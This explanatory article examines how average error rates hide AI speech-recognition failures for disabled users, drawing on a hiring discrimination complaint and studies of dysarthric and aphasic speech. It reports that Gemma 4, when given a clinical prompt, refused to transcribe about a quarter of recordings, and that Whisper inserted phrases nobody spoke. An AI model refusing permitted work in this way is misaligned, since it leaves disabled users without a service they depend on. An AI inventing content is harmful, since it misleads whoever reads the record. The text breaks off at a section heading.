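# Evaluating AI systems on the users for whom failure is most costly

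## How an average score hides the people a system fails

People who build or buy an AI system usually judge it by counting its mistakes on a set of test cases. They tend to report the result as an aggregate score, which is a single number, most often an average, that summarises performance over all the test cases or all the users. An average gives a buyer a fair idea of how many mistakes to expect overall, but it reveals almost nothing about how the system performs for a small group for whom it hardly works. Some people in such groups have far more to lose from a mistake than the typical user. A disputed hiring case from Colorado illustrates how the problem might affect one person.

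On 19 March 2025 the Colorado affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other civil rights lawyers filed a complaint against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which sells video interviewing software to employers. They filed it with the state's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of a woman identified as D.K., who is Pawnee and Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked five tax seasons for Intuit and earned a bonus in each, and her manager had encouraged her to apply for promotion. She applied and was given a HireVue interview, in which applicants film their answers to recorded questions. D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she could not find how to turn them on and had to rely on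 her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. She received an automated rejection on 13 August 2024, and six weeks later she received an email that advised her, among other things, to "practice active listening".

The technical part of the complaint concerns automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. HireVue's platform can transcribe an applicant's answers, pass the transcript to a second AI system that interprets it, and score the result against a list of job competencies. A transcription error can therefore lower the applicant's score. The ACLU cites research in which several ASR systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

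It is not settled whether any of this happened to D.K. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it accommodates all candidates. If Friedman is right, no HireVue model scored her answers, and the rest of her complaint about the interview is mostly about captions. Public Justice, her co-counsel, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and no ruling or settlement was publicly known by December 2026.

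### What a small group adds to an average

Researchers grade ASR by its word error rate (WER). They line up the software's output with a reference transcript, choosing the alignment that needs the fewest corrections, and count the words that the software substituted, inserted or deleted. Then they divide by the length of the reference:

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words in the reference

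Suppose a speaker says "take two tablets after dinner tonight" and the software writes "take ten tablets after the dinner". It has substituted "ten" for "two", inserted "the" and deleted "tonight". That is three errors against the six words spoken, a word error rate (WER) of 50%. Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%. The wrong number of tablets and the stray "the" each count as one error, though only the wrong number could hurt anybody.

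A disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each group of users. Simple arithmetic connects those separate results to the aggregate score:

overall error = sum over groups of (group share × group error)

With only two groups, the formula can be rearranged to show that the overall error equals the larger group's error plus the small group's share multiplied by the gap between the two groups' errors. The smaller that share is, the less even a wide gap changes the average.

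Dysarthria, a group of speech disorders in which nerve or muscle damage makes speech hard to articulate, gives realistic numbers. It affects about 170 people in every 100,000. ASR systems get fewer than 5% of words wrong on typical speech and more than 51% on severely dysarthric speech, according to Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. Take 5% and 51% as the two error rates, and let each of 100,000 people speak 100 words:

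| | People | Words spoken | WER | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers with dysarthria | 170 | 17,000 | 51% | 8,670 |
| Everyone else | 99,830 | 9,983,000 | 5% | 499,150 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 5.08% | 507,820 |

If a developer lowered the error rate for people with dysarthria to the same 5% as everyone else's, the average error rate would fall only from 5.08% to 5.00%, even though a useless product would now work for them. The developer could get the same improvement without helping those 170 people at all, by lowering everyone else's error rate from 5% to 4.92%. If the software instead got worse and missed every word the 170 people said, the average would rise only to 5.16%.

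The example overstates the effect because it treats every case of dysarthria as severe. Many people have a mild form, which ASR handles much better. If one in four of the 170 had severe dysarthria (an invented share) and the software served the rest as well as it serves everyone else, the average would be 5.02%, which would make the failure even harder to see.

A group's share in the formula is its share of the test data. For WER, that means its share of the words in the test, since the usual calculation divides total errors by total words. If a test set has no dysarthric speakers, the group's share is zero, and the system's failures on them cannot affect the score. A group's share of the population also doesn't match its share of the people who depend on a product, because people who cannot use a keyboard have more reason than others to talk to their devices.

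Chatbot rankings have a similar problem. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and the ranking of the chatbots changed from topic to topic. LMArena combines votes using a rating method borrowed from chess, so the formula above does not apply exactly. But someone who uses the overall ranking to choose a chatbot for legal or medical questions is still relying heavily on the preferences of programmers.

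The average is still the right number to watch for a company that wants as few errors as possible across all its customers, if every error is equally bad. But an error can harm some customers more than others.

### High-stakes users

A high-stakes user is a person for whom a failure is unusually serious, because the harm is severe, they have no fallback, or they can't notice the error. These three reasons need to be considered separately because they call for different remedies.

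The severity of an error depends on the task. A misheard song request wastes a few seconds, while a misheard answer in a job interview may lose somebody a promotion. "High-stakes" therefore describes a person in a situation, not a permanent trait. D.K. would not be a high-stakes user if she were dictating a shopping list with the text in front of her.

A fallback is another way to do a task when the system fails, such as typing when speech recognition does not work. Most users have one and hardly think about it. Alsayegh and Masood point out that for many people with motor impairments, voice control is the most practical way to operate a device, or the only one. A recognition error can leave these users unable to turn on a light, while others can type the command instead.

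Testers can easily overlook whether users are able to notice an error, partly because testers have the right answer in front of them and users often do not. In D.K.'s first year at Intuit, again according to the ACLU, the company used software to measure how closely its tax advisers kept to their scripts on customer calls. The software missed some of her words because of her accent and wrongly recorded her as straying from the script. She discovered this only because one low score looked odd beside her good ratings from customers, and because she then had a meeting with her manager about it. An adviser with middling ratings all round might never have asked. Her supervisors told her that they could not make the measurement more accurate, and Intuit moved her from the phones to text chat. The flaw in the software had therefore changed her job, although the move gave her a fallback and her overall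 ratings stayed high.

High-stakes users often belong to a minority and to the group with the highest error rate, as people with severe dysarthria do, but some belong to neither. Imagine a voice assistant that gets 20% of words wrong for speakers of a regional dialect and 5% for everyone else. Most of the dialect speakers use it to dictate messages, and they see the mistakes on the screen and retype them. Another user, a man who is paralysed from the neck down and doesn't speak the dialect, relies on the assistant to call his carer at night. A 5% error rate is dangerous for him, even though he belongs to the majority and to the group that the assistant serves best.

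A tester who compared the two dialect groups would find a real inequality that is worth fixing, because many small annoyances add up. It is up to the evaluator to decide how many retyped messages matter as much as one missed call to a carer. But the same tester would miss the paralysed man, because his group's good average hides his results. To find him, the tester would have to group people by what they use the assistant for and what they can do when it fails, information that demographic records seldom contain.

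Disaggregating the results reveals only failures that are more common in some of the chosen groups than in others, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain few test subjects or none. An evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand which groups the system might fail, which takes some knowledge of how people use the product in their daily lives.

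### How testing by group began, and how common it is

Many machine learning researchers began reporting results by group after 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and compared error rates by gender and skin type together. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Sorting by gender alone would have made the gap look smaller, because it averages darker-skinned women with lighter-skinned women, for whom the programs did better. A year later, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses and its test results for each group.

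Model cards caught on, but breaking results down by group did so only in part, judging by the survey *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected the reports that developers had published at the release of 186 foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies can build products on. They graded each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including disparate performance, which the survey defines as systematically unequal results across subpopulations. A report got 0 for no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without much explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the results.

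Of the 186 reports, 121 (65%) had nothing on that topic. Companies averaged 0.70 out of 3, below the score for a vague mention, while academic developers averaged 1.62. Among the large companies, Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67, while xAI's reports scored zero. Quarterly averages did not improve steadily from 2022 onwards. The survey predates the models of 2026, so newer reports may be better or worse.

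Across all seven topics, outside researchers' evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, against 0.77 for the developers' own. Part of that difference comes from how the survey team searched for outside studies. They searched topic by topic, so a study with nothing on a topic would rarely have been counted, whereas a developer that reported nothing on a topic scored zero. Even so, someone who wants to know how a model performs for a particular group will more often find the answer in an outside study than in the developer's report, though they may have to wait until after the model's release.

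Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers, and their answers help explain the silence. One said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than performance gaps between groups do. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews cannot establish how the whole industry thinks, but the second remark is consistent with the error rates. Closing the dysarthria gap would lower the overall error rate by 0.08 points, so a manager who watches only that rate has little reason to pay for the work.

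The 65% figure measures what developers published, and some may test by group without publishing the results. For disabled users, however, the survey probably overstates how much developers report. Its category of disparate performance includes differences between languages and accents, so a developer could earn a good grade by reporting scores in a dozen languages without testing the system with any disabled users. At most 65 of the 186 reports can therefore contain any results by disability, and the true number is probably much smaller.

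## Dysarthria: commercial speech recognition tested by severity

Outside researchers have published some of the results for people with dysarthria that developers leave out of their reports. This speech disorder can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. People with dysarthria know which words to say, but their consonants blur, their vowels shift, too much air escapes through the nose, and their rhythm and speed become irregular. The pattern varies with the cause. Parkinson's disease tends to make speech quiet, flat and breathy, while ALS makes it slower and more laboured as it advances.

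Speech recognition software learns to match sounds to words from many transcribed recordings. Most of these have come from audiobooks, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2025), a University of Illinois programme that collects recordings from disabled speakers. Audiobook narrators pronounce a "t" clearly, so software trained on their recordings may produce the wrong word when a speaker's "t" sounds closer to a "d".

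### Eight services and eight speakers

The 51% error rate for severe dysarthria comes from a test that Alsayegh and Masood ran at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow on 17 and 18 September 2025. They sent the same recordings to eight commercial services. Four were conventional ASR systems, and four were multimodal language models, which accept audio as well as text. The researchers thought the multimodal models might be able to identify unclear words from the rest of the sentence.

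The recordings came from TORGO, a public collection of speech by eight people with dysarthria, five of whom have cerebral palsy and three ALS. The collection labels two of them mild, two moderate and four severe. Alsayegh and Masood cut the 3,154 utterances to 732, mainly by dropping those with fewer than three words. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the systems recognize "yes", "stop" and other very short commands, which matter a great deal to somebody who runs a home by voice.

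The researchers ran each service at its default settings and gave it no earlier recordings of the speaker. They calculated the WER for each utterance, capped it at 100% and averaged the results. If they had pooled all the words without a cap, a single failure could have dominated the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, which would have added roughly 185 percentage points to its pooled error rate for severe speech.

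| WER by severity | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

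Most of the services handled mild dysarthria about as well as typical speech. Averaging AssemblyAI's results over all 732 utterances would give an error rate of about 27%, which is not close to its rate for any of the three severity classes. The best service also depends on the severity of the speaker's dysarthria. GPT-4o made the fewest errors on mild dysarthria but was eight points worse than AssemblyAI on severe dysarthria. Deepgram's medical version, tuned for healthcare vocabulary, did no better than its standard one, presumably because added medical vocabulary does not help it recognize blurred consonants.

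Across the eight services, 10% of the transcripts of severe speech were perfect and 28% reached the 100% cap on the error rate, so an error rate above 50% does not mean that the software got about half of every sentence right. Some of the wrong transcripts looked plausible. When one speaker said "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o wrote "The soldiers have lost." The speaker could spot the mistake on a screen, but someone who received it as a message would have no reason to doubt it.

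Error rates varied widely within the severe class, averaging 49% across the services for one man and 78% for another. The first man's error rate with AssemblyAI (36%) was lower than one moderate speaker's with Gemini 2.5 Flash (39%), so the choice of product could matter more than the severity label. The labels are rough because they do not come from a standard clinical assessment, and the speakers did not all read the same sentences. These services can fail badly for people with severe dysarthria, but four speakers are too few to give a reliable average for everyone in that group.

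The conditions were also easier than in most homes, because the speakers wore head-mounted microphones in a laboratory. Even so, none of the services responded within the half second or so that feels natural in conversation, and the fastest typically took more than one and a half seconds.

### Instructions to the model, and scores for meaning

Multimodal models accept written instructions along with the audio, so Alsayegh and Masood tested whether a prompt would help. In the longest version, they told the model that the speech was dysarthric and might be slurred, and asked for a word-for-word English transcript without guesses. A second version left out the sentence about guessing, and a third was a short request for a verbatim transcript.

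On severe speech, the full prompt lowered GPT-4o's error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to 55.3%. Both models improved for all four severe speakers, and the short prompt worked almost as well as the long one. The prompts seem to have helped mostly by keeping the models' output in English. Without a prompt, GPT-4o answered 38 of the 284 severe utterances in another language, and GPT-4o Mini 54. With any of the prompts, neither model did so more than 11 times. Even with the full prompt, GPT-4o only matched Whisper, which had received no prompt.

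Google's models rarely had this fault, and prompts did not help them with severe speech. The full prompt even raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on moderate speech from 22.5% to 27.1%. Adding the same prompt to every product would therefore make some of them worse.

To find transcripts that had many wrong words but kept the speaker's meaning, the researchers also used BERTScore and SeMaScore, two automatic scores that estimate how close a transcript is in meaning to what the speaker said. Of 1,857 transcripts with an error rate of at least 50%, only 23 scored 70 or more on BERTScore, where a perfect match scores 100. Across all the transcripts, BERTScore and WER ranked the results in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of −0.95). Judging by these scores, the high error rates on severe speech mostly reflected real losses of meaning. But the scores' designers validated them mainly on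 typical speech, and no people with dysarthria took part in the Strathclyde study to say which transcripts they would have found usable.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have since released successors to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the Strathclyde table is best read as a record of September 2025. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, May 2026) reported a larger test of 25 systems, several of them released that year. The test used 11,218 recordings from 437 participants in the Speech Accessibility Project. Clinicians had rated the recordings from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). The table for this test compares OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR (2026), the most accurate system tested.

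| Average clinical rating | Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 142 | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 80.5% | 73.6% |
| All | 11,218 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

More than two years of development brought only a small improvement for most of these speakers. The overall error rate of 13.4% looks tolerable because 86% of the recordings are rated 1 or 2 for severity, and the error rate triples between levels 2 and 3. Larger models were not reliably better. Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, got 41% of words wrong, more than Qwen3-ASR, which has only 1.7 billion. But Moure and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so their results do not show how well OpenAI's and Google's current commercial services would do.

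### A competition with hidden recordings

Between 2008 and 2023, the best error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for other speech. Progress on dysarthric speech was slower partly because researchers had so few recordings of it. Until 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*).

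To fill this gap, the Speech Accessibility Project asked volunteers to record themselves at home on their own devices. It then held a competition, linked to the 2025 Interspeech conference on speech research, using about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The organisers put different speakers in the training, development and test sets, so that a system could not do well merely by learning the voices of the test speakers.

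Competitors never received the test recordings. They submitted their software through a website, and a private server ran it on the hidden speech and returned a score. The organisers divided the test speakers into two sets of 50. Scores on the first set appeared on a public leaderboard during the competition, so a team could keep adjusting its system to raise its score. The final ranking therefore used the second set, whose scores stayed secret until the end. The organisers also removed every test sentence whose text appeared in the training data, which cut the second set from 17,752 utterances to 8,043. By contrast, anyone can download TORGO, so a company may have trained its software on the recordings that researchers later use to test it.

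Twenty-two teams submitted valid entries. The organisers compared them with Whisper large-v2, an older version of OpenAI's recogniser, which scored 17.82% on WER and 75.85% on a semantic score that estimates how much of the meaning a transcript keeps. Twelve teams beat it on WER and 17 on the semantic score. The winning team had the best results on both measures, with a WER of 8.11% and a semantic score of 88.44%. All the leading teams fine-tuned large public models, training them further on the project's recordings.

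Zheng and colleagues reported results by diagnosis for only two groups. The five best systems had average error rates of 10.06% for speakers with Parkinson's disease and 7.36% for those with ALS. The older Whisper had scored about 17% for both. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a past stroke to report their results separately. Within the Parkinson's group, the winning system's error rate per speaker averaged 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so it must have performed much worse for some people than the average suggests.

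The 8.11% figure comes from a group with fairly mild speech impairment. About three quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, because the project was recruiting only them when it made most of the recordings. The clinicians mostly rated intelligibility as minimally impaired, according to *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026). The competition showed that extra training on dysarthric speech can halve the average error rate for new speakers, but not how much it helps people with the least intelligible speech.

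A second competition, which the NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted for its 2026 programme, corrects some of this. The Speech Accessibility Project has balanced the recordings by diagnosis and chosen as its main measure the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. One track will reward systems that transcribe while the person is still talking and achieve the best combinations of speed and accuracy (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). Researchers outside the competition can apply for a data package that now holds 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 people, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*.

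### What reduces the errors

A doctor or therapist often knows the speaker's diagnosis and what is unusual about the speech, and a model that could use that information without further training would be convenient. Moure and colleagues tested this on ten models by putting the diagnosis into the prompt, then adding clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants and slow speech. Some models did about as well as before, and others got worse.

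For Mistral's Voxtral-Small, the full clinical profile raised the error rate from 13.9% to 18.9%. A profile from a speaker with a different diagnosis raised it to 19.0%, and unrelated text of the same length raised it to 17.0%. The increase evidently came from the extra text itself, not the medical facts in it. When given a clinical prompt, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, including 52% of short commands to a digital assistant. It treated the speaker's command as a request to the model and replied that it could not carry it out. Telling the model about a speaker's disability could therefore prevent that person from using the device for tasks such as turning on a light.

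Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Voxtral-Small on recordings from some speakers and tested it on the others, rotating the groups until every speaker had been tested. The average error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. A version also trained with clinical profiles reached 6.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Diagnosis | Recordings | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on audio |
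|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 7,504 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 1,594 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down syndrome | 358 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 1,762 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered the error rate for every group, and proportionally most for people with ALS. But speakers with cerebral palsy still had almost five times the error rate of those with Parkinson's disease, about the same ratio as before fine-tuning. On the 21 recordings the study classed as severe, the fine-tuned model got 62% of words wrong.

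Moure and colleagues argue that clinical profiles help a fine-tuned model with the hardest recordings. Where the model trained on audio alone had an error rate above 40%, adding profiles lowered it by 11.7 points. Some of this gain probably comes from how they chose the recordings, because a second system will tend to do better on cases chosen because the first did especially badly, even if it is no better overall. The fine-tuned Voxtral-Small also had practically the same overall results with correct and incorrect profiles, so there is little sign that it uses their content.

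A recogniser can also be trained for a single person. Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, built one for his own voice with his colleague Fernando Lobo. Strangers usually cannot follow Condado's speech, but his family and Lobo understand him well, which persuaded the two men that software could learn its patterns too. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Condado wrote and read aloud 765 short texts in Portuguese, 3 hours and 22 minutes in all, and used the recordings to fine-tune two versions of Whisper on a desktop computer.

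They tested the result on 100 new sentences that Lobo wrote and Condado recorded on a different day. The error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% for Whisper large-v3, and from 49.2% to 17.0% for the smaller medium version. Condado then made a phone app that transcribes what he says and repeats it in a synthetic voice, taking 1.85 seconds on average. He uses it to order coffee and to explain his research to people who do not understand his speech. He recorded all the test sentences in a quiet office, and Condado and Lobo report that the system does noticeably worse in noisy places. They have yet to show that people without their technical skills could do the same.

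### The product as shipped, or after the user has adapted it

These results leave a dispute about what evaluators should test. Alsayegh and Masood favour testing products out of the box. They argue that collecting recordings from each user is often impractical or burdensome, and that the people who choose assistive devices need something that works for many different users straight away. Their test showed how well a commercial service would have worked for somebody with severe dysarthria on the first day.

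Condado's experience is a good argument for testing after adaptation. An error rate of 30% would have led most people to reject Whisper, but adapting it with a few hours of recordings made it a tool he uses in everyday life. The initial test also made the choice of model look more important for him than it was, since the larger version of Whisper led the smaller one by 19 points before adaptation and by less than 5 afterward.

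However, adaptation places demands on the user that an error rate does not measure. As Condado and Lobo point out, a person without a speech disability can use Whisper at once, while Condado had to write and record his own training material. Recordings of disordered speech can reveal a medical condition, so a user who sends them to a company for training also gives up some privacy. Condado and Lobo avoided this by keeping everything on their own computer, which took expertise that few users have. For someone with ALS, the benefit might not last, because the voice may change enough within a year that the model fits it poorly.

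Companies can do much of this work themselves. According to the Speech Accessibility Project, Microsoft trained its Azure speech service on the Illinois recordings and improved its accuracy by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. Customers got the improvement without recording anything. Testing the product as shipped would measure that improvement. If every user were first given hours to train the system, a company that had done nothing could score almost as well as Microsoft.

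A company that advertises its product as suitable for people with dysarthria should therefore have to show results without adaptation, separated by severity. A therapist choosing a system for one patient also needs the adapted result, and needs to know how many hours of recording and how much technical help it required. The choice between the two tests would matter less if adaptation became quick. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached an error rate of about 5% on the competition's hidden recordings after receiving only a few examples of each speaker's voice. However, Condado and Lobo expect fine-tuning of the kind Condado did to need more recordings for more severe cases, so the people who find speaking hardest would have to record the most.

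## Aphasia and stuttering: what the standard error measure leaves out

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often a stroke. It makes words hard to find and put together, whereas dysarthria makes them hard to pronounce. A woman with aphasia may know what she wants to tell her doctor but say the wrong word, stop halfway through a sentence or start it three times. People with fluent aphasia speak in sentences that contain some wrong or made-up words. Those with non-fluent aphasia struggle to produce words and speak in short phrases.

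Aphasia affects the production of language in general, so it often impairs writing and typing as well as speech. People who have it may have no fallback when speech recognition fails, while someone who only has trouble pronouncing words can still write them down. This is partly why Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose people with aphasia for the audit of six commercial services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*.

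### Six services and 537 speakers

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews in which people retell stories and describe pictures. Mei and colleagues cut the interviews into 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 segments from a control group of 216 people without it. They collected the transcripts in the first two weeks of October 2023, and Google, for one, has since released two newer versions of its model. To calculate each group's WER, they pooled all the words its members spoke.

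| WER | Control, all segments | Aphasia, all segments | Control, matched | Aphasia, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 6% | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Google Chirp | 7% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 6% | 14% | 8% | 11% |
| Amazon AWS | 8% | 16% | 9% | 12% |
| AssemblyAI | 8% | 17% | 9% | 14% |
| Microsoft Azure | 9% | 17% | 11% | 13% |

Every service made more errors on the speech of people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points according to Mei and colleagues. The two groups also differed in other ways, such as age and education, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 1,224 segments from each group, matched for age, gender, race, education, background noise and number of words. They describe the results as consistent. Every service did still perform worse on aphasic speech, but the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

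Matching probably explains part of the drop. Control speakers averaged 100 words per segment and people with aphasia 27, so matching on length favours people with aphasia who can speak at greater length. Anomic aphasia, the mildest type, accounts for 42% of the segments from the five main types in the full sample and 52% in the matched one. The matched comparison therefore removes some of the effect of aphasia along with the effects of age and education. The full sample is a better guide to how often the services fail people with aphasia, though not to how much of the difference aphasia causes.

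Even the full sample understates the services' errors. Mei and colleagues dropped segments of fewer than four words, and any segment containing a word that was unintelligible or could not be written in ordinary spelling. Distorted words are typical of aphasia, so the audit leaves out some of the speech that software is most likely to get wrong. Pooling the words also gives more weight to people who talk more. When the researchers averaged over segments instead, Rev AI's error rate for aphasia was 19% rather than 12%.

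The table shows results for Microsoft and Google after the researchers switched from each company's default model to another of its models. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing during long pauses, which are common in aphasia, and had an error rate of 79%. Google's default model often returned an empty transcript and had an error rate of 57%. A customer with aphasia who kept the default settings would have had much worse transcription than the table shows.

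Newer evidence is thin. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites Kollapally and Akers's 2025 benchmark of four systems, in which the best had a median error rate of about 21% on aphasic speech. All four left out too many verbs. A reader who sees "the nurse my tablets" cannot tell whether the nurse brought the tablets or took them away.

### How cleaning the text changes the score

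Before testers calculate a WER, they standardise the text by applying the same cleaning rules to the reference transcript and the software's output. Nearly everyone ignores capitalisation and punctuation, so "Ball" and "ball" count as the same word. It is harder to decide how to treat filler words such as "um", word fragments, and repetitions. People with aphasia produce many of these, so the decision affects their scores more than other people's.

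Mei and colleagues give an example from a speaker with aphasia: "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". If the reference keeps everything, it has 13 words, counting the fragment. If the testers remove fillers, fragments and repetitions, it has eight: "He wanted to, they were having a ball". Suppose one service returns exactly those eight words, and another returns all 13 but writes "bowl" instead of the final "ball":

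| Transcript | WER with everything kept | WER after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| The eight cleaned words | 38.5% (5 of 13) | 0% (0 of 8) |
| All 13 words, with "bowl" for the final "ball" | 7.7% (1 of 13) | 12.5% (1 of 8) |

The cleaning rule decides which service wins, although neither transcript has changed.

Something similar happened in the audit. Before the researchers removed anything from the transcripts, Rev AI had the highest error rate of the six services for people with aphasia, at 78%, and Google had the lowest, at 32%. Once they removed filler words, Rev AI's rate dropped to 20%, the lowest of the six. (These figures are averages over segments.) Presumably Rev AI had left out most of the "ums", each of which counted as an error until the researchers removed them from the reference too.

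Mei and colleagues write that the averages under all the cleaning methods are within two points of each other, but their detailed results contradict this. Rev AI's error rate changed by almost 60 points, and even excluding the uncleaned text, AssemblyAI's fell from 30% to 24% as the cleaning went further. A company that publishes a single error rate could therefore choose the cleaning method that makes its product look best.

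To find out which rule people with aphasia would choose, the researchers surveyed seven members of a support group at Boston University. Five said speech recognition worked "moderately well" for them, one "very well" and one "not well at all". All six who answered the question about transcripts preferred the most heavily cleaned version, because it was closest to what they had meant to say. The audit's main results follow that preference. But some participants still in speech therapy also saw a use for less polished transcripts, as a record of their progress, and several wanted to be able to choose. Six people who attend a conversation group cannot represent everyone with aphasia, especially those who can hardly speak.

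### Differences between types of aphasia

As with dysarthria, error rates vary widely around the average. Across the six services, the error rate was 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia. Clinicians divide both types of aphasia further by whether a person can understand speech and repeat phrases.

| Type | Typical speech | Speakers | Average WER |
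|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Fluent, with good understanding and repetition | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | Fluent, with good understanding but poor repetition | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with poor understanding | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | Halting, with better understanding | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | Severe difficulty with speaking, understanding and repeating | 12 | 30.5% |

The ranking of the services changed too, with Whisper third of the six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. A rehabilitation clinic that chose Whisper for its results with mild cases could be giving its most impaired patients the worst of the six. However, the global group had only 12 speakers, so the order of the services there is uncertain.

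Part of the difficulty comes from pauses. Silence took up 30% of the average recording of a speaker with aphasia and 18% of the average recording of a control speaker. In a statistical model that also included age, gender, race, education and background noise, each extra percentage point of silence raised the WER by about 0.2 points. The difference in pauses would therefore add almost three points to the WER for speakers with aphasia. Having aphasia added another 6.6 points. Background noise made little difference in these recordings, which were mostly quiet.

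All six services had higher error rates for men with aphasia than for women with aphasia, and the gap was wider among people with non-fluent aphasia. In the control group, the services also made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, but that group included only four Black people.

### Invented phrases

Word error rate (WER) gives every wrong word the same weight. Mei and colleagues point out that if a speaker says "the metrics", the transcripts "metrics" and "the mets" both have a WER of 50%, though only the first keeps the meaning. This complaint is old, but newer speech recognition systems have made it more serious because some of them generate text much as a chatbot does and can hallucinate, writing fluent phrases that nobody spoke.

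In 2024 Allison Koenecke, who also worked on the aphasia audit, and several colleagues documented Whisper inserting words that speakers had not said. One speaker described falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something". Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added 18 words, including the claim that the speaker "took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". In a 1,000-word consultation, those 18 insertions would raise the WER by 1.8 percentage points, the same increase as 18 unwanted repetitions of "the".

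No automatic method reliably finds hallucinations, so Mei and colleagues checked transcripts by hand. They used several automatic scores to select the 1,198 most suspicious transcripts, then read them and listened to the recordings where necessary. They confirmed hallucinations in 56 transcripts, all produced by Whisper. Of these, 53 came from people with aphasia (1.2% of that group's segments) and three from the control group (0.2%).

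Most of these hallucinations would be easy to spot. In 35 transcripts Whisper had switched to another language, and in 16 it had produced text such as YouTube captions or website content. Only two contained a plausible continuation of what the person had said. But the researchers read only transcripts with extreme scores, and a few believable words at the end of a long, accurate transcript would hardly affect those scores. They probably missed some hallucinations, and those are likely to be the more believable kind.

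The researchers also altered 241 recordings in seven ways, for example by adding noise or cutting the speaker off mid-sentence. Whisper hallucinated in 7.8% of these transcripts, compared with 0.9% in the main audit. Loud noise throughout the recording and cutting it off early both significantly increased the number of hallucinations. When a recording stopped early, Whisper sometimes added a predicted word or two at the end. There were 85 hallucinations for people with aphasia and 65 for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

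### Invented content in medical notes

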